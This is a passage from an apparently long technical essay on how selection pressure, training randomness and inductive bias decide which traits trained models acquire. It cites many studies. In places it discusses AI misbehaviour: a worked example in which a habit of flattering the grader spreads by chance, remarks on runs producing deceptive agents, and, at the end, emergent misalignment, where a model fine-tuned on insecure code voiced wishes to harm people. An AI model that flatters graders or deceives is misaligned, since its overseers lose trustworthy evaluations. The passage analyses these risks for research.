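A developer can't always make selection outweigh chance by raising $\beta$. Rattray and Shapiro (1996), in *The dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a simple learning problem*, call the opposite conclusion nonsense and trace it to the assumption of an infinite population. In a finite population, selection can't move the population beyond its best existing member. A very high $\beta$ also makes one or two top scorers the parents of nearly the whole population, which then inherits their accidental traits.

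Measurement error makes this worse. Rattray and Shapiro studied a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search that also mixes parts of different parents. Its members were perceptrons (very simple networks), here with weights of only $+1$ or $-1$, which had to learn to classify patterns as a "teacher" perceptron did. In every generation, each member took a test on its own fresh batch of examples. A lucky batch earned a member extra copies whatever its real ability. For weak selection and large problems, Rattray and Shapiro found that a random error of size $\sigma$ in the score multiplies the effects of finite population size by $e^{(\beta\sigma)^2}$. The population then drifts as if it had only

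$$N_e=N\,e^{-(\beta\sigma)^2}$$

members. Biologists call $N_e$ the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift.

A bigger population or a bigger test can compensate for errors in the scores. Rattray and Shapiro simulated populations of 90, 120 and 163, with test batches sized according to their formula. All three closely followed the progress of a population of 60 with error-free scores. They also worked out which combination takes the least computation, and it uses about 2.7 times as many members as the error-free case needs. Their full theory agreed less well with simulations when the batches were small and the errors large.

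Together, the two formulas give a rough idea of which traits a search over language models can reliably select. Suppose 40 models, each about 70 percent accurate, take a test of 200 fresh questions in each generation. The random error in a score is then about 3.2 percentage points. Suppose a habit of flattering the grader adds a tenth of a point. At $\beta=10$ the habit has $s=0.01$, the effective population size is 36, and their product is 0.36, so chance mostly determines whether the habit spreads. A higher $\beta$ increases $s$ but shrinks $N_e$. The product peaks at about 0.5, near $\beta=22$, so no setting of $\beta$ would make selection on this habit reliable. At $\beta=22$, a skill worth five points would have a product of about 48. The models could thus improve steadily at the task while any trait that barely affects the score is left to chance, however much the developer cares about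 it.

This calculation assumes new questions every time. If the developer keeps using the same 200, a model that happens to suit them keeps its advantage and passes it on, so the error works like selection for a slightly wrong target. Rattray and Shapiro left reused examples to later work.

The same calculation applies to a developer choosing between two checkpoints whose true accuracies are 70 and 71 percent. If each takes a separate test of 200 questions, the better one scores higher about 59 percent of the time. With 10,000 questions each, it scores higher about 94 percent of the time.

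Programs that copy models by rank use only the order of their scores. Borghi and colleagues trained 500 small networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, and at each update they replaced the bottom 20 percent with copies of the top 20 percent. They scored each network by its average reward over its most recent attempts. Averaging over more attempts gave steadier scores and faster improvement, which is what we would expect if ranking errors had been making selection less effective.

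### Selection among very small language models

Dalla Riva ran a Wright-Fisher process on transformer language models small enough that he could measure every quantity in the theory. In each generation, the program drew parents with probability proportional to their fitness. Each model also had a "risk", a measure of error (lower is better).

Since he knew each model's risk $R_i$ and its chance $p_i$ of being drawn, he could calculate what the draw should do. For $N$ independent draws, the average risk of the selected parents has an expected value and a variance of

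$$\mu=\sum_i p_iR_i,\qquad \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i p_iR_i^2-\mu^2\Big).$$

Dalla Riva subtracted the expected change in average risk from the actual change and divided by the standard deviation. If the two differ only through sampling luck, the resulting numbers should have a root-mean-square size of 1, and the calculated 95 percent band should contain 95 percent of them. The actual figures were 1.05 and 96 percent. The effects of selection added up over the generations and lowered the average risk, with a pressure he describes as weak but persistent.

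The program drew the parents by the same rule that the calculation assumes, which makes the close match less impressive. The match confirms that the accounting works with real networks and measured scores, and that luck in the draw is enough to explain the ups and downs in average risk during selection. It is not evidence that developers choose models this way. Dalla Riva gives no population size for this run, so readers can't calculate $Ns$ to check how weak the pressure was.

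Another of Dalla Riva's experiments shows selection more plainly. As the previous section described, models learned to tell correct from scrambled brackets when their training code contained brackets. Dalla Riva then let the share of code with brackets evolve. Each member of the population was a training recipe with its own share, and recipes left more copies if their models predicted correctly bracketed code better than scrambled code. Over 25 generations the average share rose unevenly from 0.47 to 0.89. For comparison, a yes-or-no trait would need an advantage of about 9 percent per generation to spread from 47 to 89 percent of a population in that time.

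Every model in this experiment was trained only to predict the next piece of text. The evaluation score indicated which recipes would become common, but the training objective didn't, since a model can also predict bracket-free code perfectly well. Anyone trying to predict traits from "the objective" therefore has to include the tests developers use to decide what to keep.

This is harder to do outside the laboratory. Dalla Riva thinks that deliberate design and borrowing between companies may only speed up the search for the same target. He is more worried that the target itself may change, because a model's success may depend on which rivals exist, the tasks may change quickly, and engineers may alter what counts as success.

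### What an infinite population leaves out

As $N$ grows, the random part of the Wright-Fisher process shrinks towards zero and only the systematic part remains. Without mutation, the share $x$ of a trait then follows the replicator equation, $dx/dt=s\,x(1-x)$, which also describes some kinds of learning among interacting agents. Borghi and colleagues derive a version with mutation for population-based training.

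They start with a limit theorem. If the loss and the fitness function are smooth enough and the training noise is of a simple kind, then the distribution of weights and hyperparameters across the population becomes deterministic as the number of networks goes to infinity and the updates become continuous in time. Next they assume that training is much faster than selection, so that the weights settle into a stable distribution for each choice of hyperparameters $h$. What then counts in selection is an effective fitness,

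$$\bar F(h)=\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{F(\theta,h)}\big],$$

where the average is over the weights $\theta$ that training with $h$ tends to produce. This isn't quite the average score. If scores follow a bell curve, it equals their mean plus half their variance, so of two settings with the same mean score, selection favours the one with the more variable results.

When selection and mutation are both weak, the density $\rho(h)$ of networks with hyperparameters $h$ follows the replicator-mutator equation:

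$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\rho\,\big(\bar F(h)-\langle\bar F\rangle\big)+\frac{\sigma_m^2}{2}\,\Delta\rho.$$

In the first term, $\langle\bar F\rangle$ is the population's average effective fitness. Settings with effective fitness above this average become more common, and the rest become rarer. The second term is mutation of strength $\sigma_m$, which spreads the population out ($\Delta$ is the Laplacian, the operator that describes diffusion). No term for drift remains, and the luck of individual training runs is averaged out.

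For the closely related equation without the weak-selection assumption, Borghi and colleagues prove that the population's average hyperparameters approach the best ones exponentially fast, to within any chosen tolerance. The proof assumes a single best setting, strong enough selection and a starting population that reaches arbitrarily close to that setting. An infinite population can meet the last condition because it can cover the whole range of settings from the start. Forty networks cover at most forty settings, and perhaps none is near the best one. Getting closer then requires a useful mutation, because even strong selection only copies settings that are already present.

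The limit also can't represent the risk that a new trait dies out by chance while it is still rare. Under the replicator equation, a trait with $s=0.01$ that starts in one model out of 1,000 always spreads, and reaches half the population after about 700 generations. In the finite process, the same trait dies out 98 percent of the time.

In one set of simulations by Borghi and colleagues, the distribution of hyperparameters became visibly less noisy as the population grew from 1,000 to 100,000. These populations are far larger than the 40 language models mentioned above. Borghi and colleagues leave finite-population effects to future research.

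They also leave open what happens when several settings are equally good. One of their experiments used the Himmelblau function, a standard test problem with four solutions that score exactly the same. All 100,000 agents started in a small square around the origin, and the population ended up concentrated around one solution. The starting position could explain this, or noise might lower scores less around that solution than around the others. Chance could also explain it, even in such a large population, because under strong selection a few early winners can become the ancestors of everyone else.

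## Chance within and between training runs

Averaging over an infinite population of training runs removes the effect of chance, but a developer about to release a model often has only one run to judge from. Repeating that run with a new seed would produce different weights, even with the same recipe, data and objective. Some traits would hardly change, while others might go from absent to fully present.

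### Where the randomness comes from

A network starts with random weights because units that began with identical weights would receive identical updates and never learn different things. Training then takes the data in random order, in small groups called batches, and uses each batch to estimate how the weights should change. Some methods add noise on purpose. Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, learn by removing new random noise that the training program adds at every step. In reinforcement learning, the agent also samples its actions at random, so chance affects which experiences it learns from. Even two runs with the same random seed can end with different weights, because processors that share the work may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

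Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of starting weights and data order separately in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained a language model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text, five times per condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. These deviations are small compared with the drop in loss of almost 0.1 from making a model ten times larger under the standard recipe in the same project.

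If the two sources acted independently, changing both should have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs per condition allow only rough estimates, but the shortfall has a plausible explanation. Training may be so sensitive that almost any small disturbance, whatever its source, grows until it produces the full amount of variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) supports this view. It repeats an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights produced the usual disagreement between runs, though the result depends on how long training lasts.

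Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, found a limit to this sensitivity. They trained several hundred diffusion-type image generators and scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). The standard deviation between runs was 0.44 when everything random changed, 0.34 when only the training noise did, 0.29 for starting weights alone and 0.22 for data order alone. When they fixed all three, leaving only the rounding differences between processors, the weights still typically ended up 5 to 6 percent apart. But the standard deviation of the scores fell to 0.05, less than the variation from drawing new images from one finished model. This may not contradict the single-bit result, because Summers and Dinneen looked at individual predictions, while FID describes a whole set of images.

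### Learning rate and batch size

Two settings largely determine how strongly this randomness acts during training. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and the batch size $B$ is the number of examples behind each estimate. Averaging over $B$ examples gives the estimate a random error with variance $\sigma^2/B$. If the slope and the noise stay roughly constant, $k$ steps move the weights by a distance proportional to $\eta k$, and the accumulated random error has a variance of

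$$k\,\eta^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{B}=(\eta k)\cdot\frac{\eta}{B}\,\sigma^2.$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance, but it halves the variance of the random part of the movement over that distance. Doubling the batch size also halves this variance. A low learning rate or a large batch therefore has much the same effect as a large population in the Wright-Fisher process. The formula applies to plain gradient descent with independent batches, and methods that rescale each step need a different one.

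Real training follows this only loosely. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers at each of thirteen learning rates, and a rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. Lower rates did worse on both, perhaps because those runs had not finished learning in the time allowed. Raising the rate to 1.0 increased the standard deviation of the test score only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but Jordan estimates that it made the variance in the networks' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images, five times as large.

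### Weights that wander at equal loss

Chance can have the most effect on an agent's traits where different traits give the same loss. In the maze from the first section, the window is always beside the left door. Suppose an agent scores a door by adding a weight $w_1$ if it is the left door and a weight $w_2$ if it has a window beside it. Training pushes the left door's score, $w_1+w_2$, towards 1. Since the left door and the window always appear together, every update changes both weights by the same amount.

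An agent that starts with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 ends with 0.6 and 0.4. One that starts with −0.2 and 0.4 ends with 0.2 and 0.8. Both have zero loss and both go left, so the training objective doesn't favor either agent. If the developer moves the window to the right-hand door, the first agent still goes left and the second follows the window, because they started with different weights.

Now suppose something repeatedly raises one weight, chosen at random each time, by 0.001 and lowers the other by the same amount. Batch noise can't do this here because it affects both weights equally, but rounding errors or noise that a developer adds to the weights could. The sum of the weights doesn't change, so the loss doesn't either, and training doesn't reverse the nudges. Their typical combined effect grows with the square root of their number, so 10,000 nudges typically move each weight by about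 0.1. That is enough to make an agent with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 start following the window.

In a large network the loss is rarely perfectly flat in any direction, and many developers add a penalty on large weights that would pull these two back towards equality. Still, in the generators that differed only in rounding, the weights moved noticeably while the score barely changed.

### One learner with two actions

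A simple learner shows how the same objective can predict a trait well or badly. The example is an original illustration, not a published experiment. The learner leaves the maze by the left door with probability $x$ and otherwise by the right. It follows Cross's rule, named after the economist John Cross: after an action with reward $r$, the probability $x$ of the chosen action rises by

$$a\,r\,(1-x),$$

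where $a$ is the learning rate. The other action's probability falls by the same amount.

Say that both doors pay 0.5, that $a=0.2$ and that the learner starts at $x=0.5$. If it happens to go left first, $x$ rises to 0.55. Going left again would raise it to 0.595, while going right would lower it to 0.495. For any value of $x$, the expected change is

$$x\cdot a r(1-x)-(1-x)\cdot a r x=0.$$

So on average the learner goes nowhere. But each individual learner ends up always using the same door. To see why, take $x(1-x)$, which is largest when the learner is undecided and zero when it always does the same thing. After one step its expected value is exactly

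$$(1-a^2r^2)\,x(1-x).$$

With these numbers it shrinks by 1 percent per step, from 0.25 at the start to about 0.00001 after 1,000 steps, when almost every learner has settled on one door. Since the average of $x$ across learners stays at 0.5, half of them settle on each door. A developer who trained twenty learners would see each one choose consistently, but which door each chose would be as random as a coin toss, and nothing in the reward would explain it.

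Suppose instead that the left door pays 0.55 and the right 0.45. The expected change in $x$ is now $0.1\,a\,x(1-x)$, and its variance is about $0.25\,a^2\,x(1-x)$. Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, as in the derivation of Kimura's formula, and the same diffusion approximation gives the probability that the learner settles on the better door:

$$u=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4/a}}.$$

| Learning rate | Chance of settling on the better door | Steps to reach $x=0.99$ if luck played no part |
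|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88.1% | 230 |
| 0.1 | 98.2% | 460 |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 920 |

The rewards are the same in every row. With the highest learning rate, about one learner in eight permanently adopts the worse habit, because a few early successes on the right make it unlikely to try the left again. With the lowest, about one in 3,000 does. Keeping the rate at 0.2 but averaging over four actions before each update gives the same 99.97 percent chance of learning the better habit as the lowest rate. It also takes the same total experience, 230 updates of four actions each, as expected from the ratio $\eta/B$.

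Details of the algorithm can matter as much as the learning rate. Many reinforcement-learning methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, before updating. If this learner subtracts 0.5, a left exit counts as +0.05 and a right exit as −0.05. Going left then makes left more likely, and going right makes right less likely, so the learner always ends up favouring the left door, which has the higher reward. If both rewards were 0.5, every update would be zero, and the learner would stay undecided instead of settling on one door at random.

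### Models that score alike and behave differently

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) report an early measurement of how much language models vary between training runs. They took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On new examples like those in training, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

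McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. On such pairs the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Matching words and using grammar both work well enough on the training data, and the seed affected how much each model relied on each rule. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that a learner with weak inductive biases is equally likely to reach.

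*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models using grammar and the models using the shortcut occupy separate basins, regions of possible weights with low loss and higher loss between them. Small random steps can move the weights around within a basin but are unlikely to carry them out of it. For these models, chance seems to have acted mainly by determining which basin a run entered.

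*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made "underspecification" the usual name for this problem. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but differ in ways that matter elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures this by training models to perform alike on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. The more such models a researcher can find, the less the task determines the solution. The paper also warns that one model's success on unfamiliar data may be an accident.

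Pre-training from scratch seems to vary less between seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The models went through the same learning phases at about the same times, and models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Two of the fifty runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

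Models with equal accuracy still often gave different answers. Agreement between seeds on individual questions was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four options chosen about equally often, this means two seeds gave the same answer roughly 62 percent of the time. Small models guess a lot, so much of this disagreement may not reflect lasting dispositions. Gender bias scores also varied considerably between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

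Robustness can vary much more than accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, they ran a program that tries to prove that no tiny change to the pixels can alter the network's answer. The standard deviation across networks was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy and 28.9 points for the share of images with a proof, which averaged 54 percent.

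That contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Le and Cao stopped each run when its test accuracy reached 99.4 percent, which keeps the accuracies close together. The spread they report is also the largest among the pixel changes they tried, and it occurs where the average falls steeply, from 82 percent of images with proofs at a slightly smaller change to 22 percent at a slightly larger one. Judging by that slope, the networks may differ by only about a seventh in the size of the change they can withstand. The differences still appear to be real, because networks that did well on half of the digit images almost always did well on the other half, with a correlation above 0.96. In a second experiment, on detecting frost in images of Mars, the correlation was sometimes as low as 0.31.

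### Retraining compared with resampling

The error bars in machine-learning papers often show only how much a score would change with new test questions or new samples from the same model. Two studies from 2026 found that training the model again changed the score more.

Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of one image generator with different random seeds and scored ten sets of images from each. The standard deviation of scores between copies was 3.2 times that between sets from the same copy. Generating more images from one copy would therefore measure that copy's score precisely but give almost no information about the training recipe. Larger models and longer training hardly reduced the relative spread between copies. The spread was only 1 to 2 percent of the average score, so the objective still predicts image quality well. However, a run with a lucky seed could reach a given score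 with as little as half the computation of an unlucky one.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek. They compared several versions of the training data before repeating one run with new seeds. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on their test, a range of 7.7 points, compared with a sampling error of plus or minus 3.4. Every earlier difference between data sets had been smaller than that range, so they withdrew five conclusions.

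In the same three runs, all three models reasoned in Greek, which the original model had never done in 1,000 attempts, and the typical length of their reasoning was similar, at 132 to 152 words. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line varied widely, at 10, 41 and 3 percent. The seed also affected how often a model gave a definite answer to logic questions. In one case, changing only the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because it labelled them "unknown" instead.

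Kirouane and Petrocheilos had only three runs, so they could not estimate the size of the variation precisely. Their 95 percent interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The pattern nevertheless makes sense, because fine-tuning rewarded Greek in every example of reasoning and so left little room for chance to affect which language the model used.

### Outcomes with two peaks

A trait's standard deviation across training runs doesn't show whether models vary by degree or fall into separate groups, and it takes many runs to tell. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers per model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the distribution of scores had two peaks, one for models that had learned a method that works for longer numbers and one for models that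 mostly failed.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in grammar. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "my unicorn that can sing does move", the first rule correctly gives "does my unicorn that can sing move?" and the second gives "can my unicorn that sing does move?". They trained 80 models per setting. Among six-layer models trained on data that mostly favoured the correct rule, most followed it in every test sentence, but some never did.

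Chance still mattered in models with more capacity. Three-layer models clustered around 70 percent, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule properly. Six-layer models applied a rule consistently, but the seed still affected which one. Some still learned the incorrect rule even when they were given only sentences that favoured the correct one.

For a larger model, 80 complete training runs would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a finished language model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the data, one group of models learned to answer in the required format and another scored almost zero. When questions made up more than 20 percent, all 80 models learned the format. All 80 copies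 of a model three times as large learned it with only 10 percent. These experiments randomised only part of each network, so results might vary more or less across 80 full training runs.

Zhao and colleagues also found the two peaks in continuous measures of error on the multiple-choice and grammar tests, so pass-or-fail scoring alone doesn't explain them. The overall training loss had a single smooth peak, and a developer who watched only the loss would have had no warning that the runs were splitting into groups. Averaging across runs also hides such groups, as it did with the maze agents. When runs split like this, the odds of a run landing in each group may change gradually with the data or model size, while a developer who trains one model at each size sees a sudden jump.

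### When the variation is only test noise

Jordan's main argument is that much of the variation between runs is harmless. He trained 60,000 image classifiers with the same recipe, and their scores on a test of 10,000 images differed by up to 1.4 percentage points. Keeping only the best models would have gained him little. When he split the test in half, the top quarter of models on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other.

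His explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent mistakes. Across runs, 36.2 percent of the networks recognised one difficult image and 60.7 percent recognised another. If the two events were independent, 21.97 percent should have recognised both, and 21.83 percent did. Each network is therefore right about a somewhat different set of images, and the total varies as it would in a long series of weighted coin tosses. Coin tosses alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves

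$$\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}\approx 0.03,$$

which is about how much the networks' true accuracy varies.

This result applies to average accuracy on inputs like those in training, once a network has finished learning. A single run is usually enough to measure that trait. How a network classifies a particular image still depends on the seed. The result also fails for runs that stopped early, where Jordan estimates that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.52 points, and for some unstable fine-tuning. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, its true accuracy varied by about 2 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller version.

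Training runs can differ more on unfamiliar data, and this is the exception that matters most for an agent's character. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated that their true accuracy on similar photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points. On sketches of the same objects, it was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. He does not establish why.

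Part of the answer may be whether a network's responses to different inputs vary together. Suppose a test has $n$ questions, a fraction $p$ of runs shows the trait on any one of them, and the correlation between two questions across runs is $\rho$. The variance of the trait level between runs is then

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{n}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\rho\right].$$

With 10,000 questions and $p=0.5$, the standard deviation is half a percentage point if the answers are independent. A correlation of 0.01 between answers raises it to 5 points, and asking more questions would hardly lower it. If one learned rule governs every answer, as in the grammar experiment, the correlation is close to 1 and the standard deviation approaches 50 points. Preferences, strategies and a tendency to deceive would affect many answers at once, so Jordan's result for image classification gives little reason to expect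 them to be equally stable.

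## What the learning algorithm favours among equally good solutions

Some traits appear in run after run even though another trait would have scored just as well. The CoinRun agents could earn full reward by pursuing the coin or by going right, and they consistently went right across random seeds. Someone who had watched ten of these agents could have predicted the eleventh's behaviour fairly confidently without knowing anything more about the reward. Such traits result from inductive bias, which can come from the network's architecture, the training method or the model that training starts from.

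Bias differs from drift in that it pushes every batch of agents the same way. With drift alone, each of twenty maze agents would pick a door as if by a fair coin toss. One batch might lean left and the next right, and all twenty agents would agree in only about one batch in 500,000.

### How an algorithm breaks a tie

A small change to the earlier maze example shows where a direction can come from. (This illustration is original, like the learner with two actions.) As before, the weight $w_1$ counts towards the score of the left door and $w_2$ towards the score of the door with the window, but the window is now bright and enters the network as 3 instead of 1. The left door has the window, so it scores $w_1+3w_2$, and training pushes this score towards 1.

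Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so $w_2$ moves three times as far as $w_1$. An agent that starts with both weights at zero ends with 0.1 and 0.3. If the developer then moves the window to the right-hand door, that door scores 0.9 and the left door 0.1, so the agent follows the window. Weights of 1 and 0 would have earned the same reward in training, but the agent would always go left. The window also limits $w_1$, which stops at 0.1 because no error remains once the score reaches 1. Without a window, $w_1$ would have reached 1.

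If the starting weights are random, chance again affects which trait an agent acquires. If they are drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, all but about one agent in 80,000 will follow the window. With a standard deviation of 1, only 66 percent will. To predict the trait, a developer would have to know how bright the window is and how large the starting weights are, and neither is part of the reward.

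### The volume argument

A program could also find weights that fit without gradient descent, by drawing random weights until a set gives the left door a score very close to 1. In the maze example, this would produce window-followers exactly as often as gradient descent does, provided the random weights come from the same bell curve as the starting weights. In that case, the training method makes no difference, and the trait depends only on how much of the space of fitting weights each habit takes up.

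According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that work on new data take up much more of a real network's weight space than solutions that don't, so almost any method of fitting the training data will find a solution that works on new data. Researchers proposed the hypothesis to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, put a version of this in terms of probability. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function $f$. If $f$ fits the training data $S$, its probability among all the random networks that fit is

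$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit. Since $P(S)$ is the same for every $f$, the data rule out some functions but leave the ratios between the others unchanged. Ties are therefore broken by $P(f)$, which is fixed before training begins. It is also very uneven. A great many settings of the weights produce the same simple function, while a complicated function needs a more exact setting, and earlier work had found that $P(f)$ falls roughly exponentially as functions become more complex.

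Mingard and colleagues tested whether gradient descent follows these probabilities by training a network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, each time recording its answers on 100 test images. There are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers, yet a few dozen of them accounted for 90 percent of the runs. The same few dozen dominated the researchers' estimate of what random sampling would produce, and a set's probability under training was usually within a factor of ten of its estimated probability under random sampling. They found similar agreement with other training methods and on other tasks, including judging film reviews.

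This agreement is less surprising than the figure of $10^{30}$ makes it look, because both methods got about 98 percent of the images right and only 5,051 sets of answers contain two mistakes or fewer. Mistakes on different images were also nearly independent, so the two methods may mainly have agreed about which images are hard. A factor of ten would matter a great deal to a developer who wanted to know whether 1 percent or 10 percent of runs produce a deceptive agent. Mingard and colleagues studied only two-way classification, and their estimates of random sampling rely on an approximation for very wide networks. They describe the remaining differences as second-order effects that depend on training settings.

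### Replacing gradient descent with random search

A more direct test is to train without gradients. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with several methods, including the random drawing of weights just described, which they called "guess and check". They found that, with few training examples, these methods did about as well on new data as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent with random batches. They couldn't use much larger training sets, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. A random function gives the right labels for 16 images in two classes about once in 65,000 tries, and for 32 images about once in four billion.

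Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the tie to an unusual choice of starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks by each method, all of which correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' large starting weights, the SGD networks averaged 83.6 percent on new images and the guess and check networks 82.8 percent. With standard starting weights, the SGD average rose to 96.3 percent, while the guess and check average hardly changed. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the answers are right. Training then nearly stops, and the networks stay close to their starting weights, much as the maze agents with large starting weights did. In this experiment, then, SGD itself favoured solutions that did better on new images, an effect hidden in the earlier comparison.

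The architecture also affects which solutions are favoured. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' result held when their experiment was repeated with a different loss function, but not with a network designed to have no preference for simple functions. Random weights that fit the data are good solutions only if the architecture makes simple functions common.

Studies disagree about how a network's width and depth affect guess and check. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that it gets worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a network. Peleg and Hein had found that width made little difference and that depth made it worse. Nobody seems to have a rule that explains both results.

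The amount of data may explain part of the wider disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that the experiments against the hypothesis used at most 32 training examples, while a study by Yang and colleagues that supported it used many more. Guess and check doesn't work with larger training sets, so Pakman and colleagues used a random walk that changes a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The walk can estimate how many networks have each combination, even when those networks are extremely rare.

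With 30 training images of digits, the typical network that fitted all of them scored 28.5 percent on new images, and gradient descent reached 58.7 percent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5, so the gap shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. The gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 in all six combinations of network and data set, though in one it partly reopened after shrinking. The networks were small and had only weights of $+1$ or $-1$, so it would be rash to extend the trend to a modern language model. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that the solutions with the most volume also change with the amount of data. A trait with an advantage in volume in a small trial could therefore lose it in the full training run.

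These experiments measured accuracy, not preferences or honesty, but they bear on what a developer would need to know to predict a trait. Peleg and Hein found that changing only the starting weights moved SGD's accuracy by almost 13 points, so volume alone does not determine the outcome. If it did, the training data and the architecture would be enough to predict a trait, and the developer could ignore the learning rate and other training settings.

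### Features that are easy to learn

The agent came to use the bright window because it could learn that cue quickly. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) was an early demonstration of this effect in real networks. Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers on pictures in which two properties, such as colour and shape, always occurred together, so either one gave the right label. The trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture. (The agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line had a similar preference for colour.) Training sometimes made the less clearly represented property harder to recover than it had been at the start, although that property predicted the label perfectly.

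Hermann and Lampinen found this order before training. They took networks with random weights and measured how well a simple linear readout could recover each property from their internal activity. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. Anyone could have used this measurement, which takes little compute, to predict which property training would favour.

Networks can also rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. In another experiment, each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy clue, which a single layer could read, and the second half contained a hard clue, which required combining several digits. The networks relied more on the easy clue even when it was right only 80 percent of the time and the hard clue was right 90 percent of the time.

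With unlimited data, this result would show a bias outweighing the objective, because the best predictions from the easy clue alone have a loss of 0.72 bits, compared with 0.47 for the hard one. But there were only 256 training examples, and a network of this size could probably memorise the exceptions to either clue. If so, the two solutions scored nearly the same in training, and choosing the easy clue led to worse predictions only on new inputs.

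Ease of learning also affects how much training runs differ. Hermann and Lampinen compared the internal representations of networks trained separately on the same task. The average correlation was 0.62 for networks that classified shapes and 0.41 for networks that classified textures, which were harder to learn. A stronger bias therefore leaves less variation between runs.

### Fine-tuning and what the model already has

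Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a lot, which gives the algorithm a new source of bias. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had security flaws. When they asked it about other things, the model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect.

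The training loss covered only the code. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful could fit the examples, and so could a generally malicious model. Suppose, for illustration, that before fine-tuning the narrow disposition had a probability of one in a million and the malicious disposition had a probability of one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but general malice is plausibly the more common pattern, since human writing contains many villains and few kind people who sabotage only software. If both dispositions predict the code equally well, Mingard and colleagues' formula leaves the malicious one a thousand times as likely as the narrow one, however much insecure code the developer adds. To change the ratio, the developer would need examples on which the two differ, such as harmless answers to ordinary questions.

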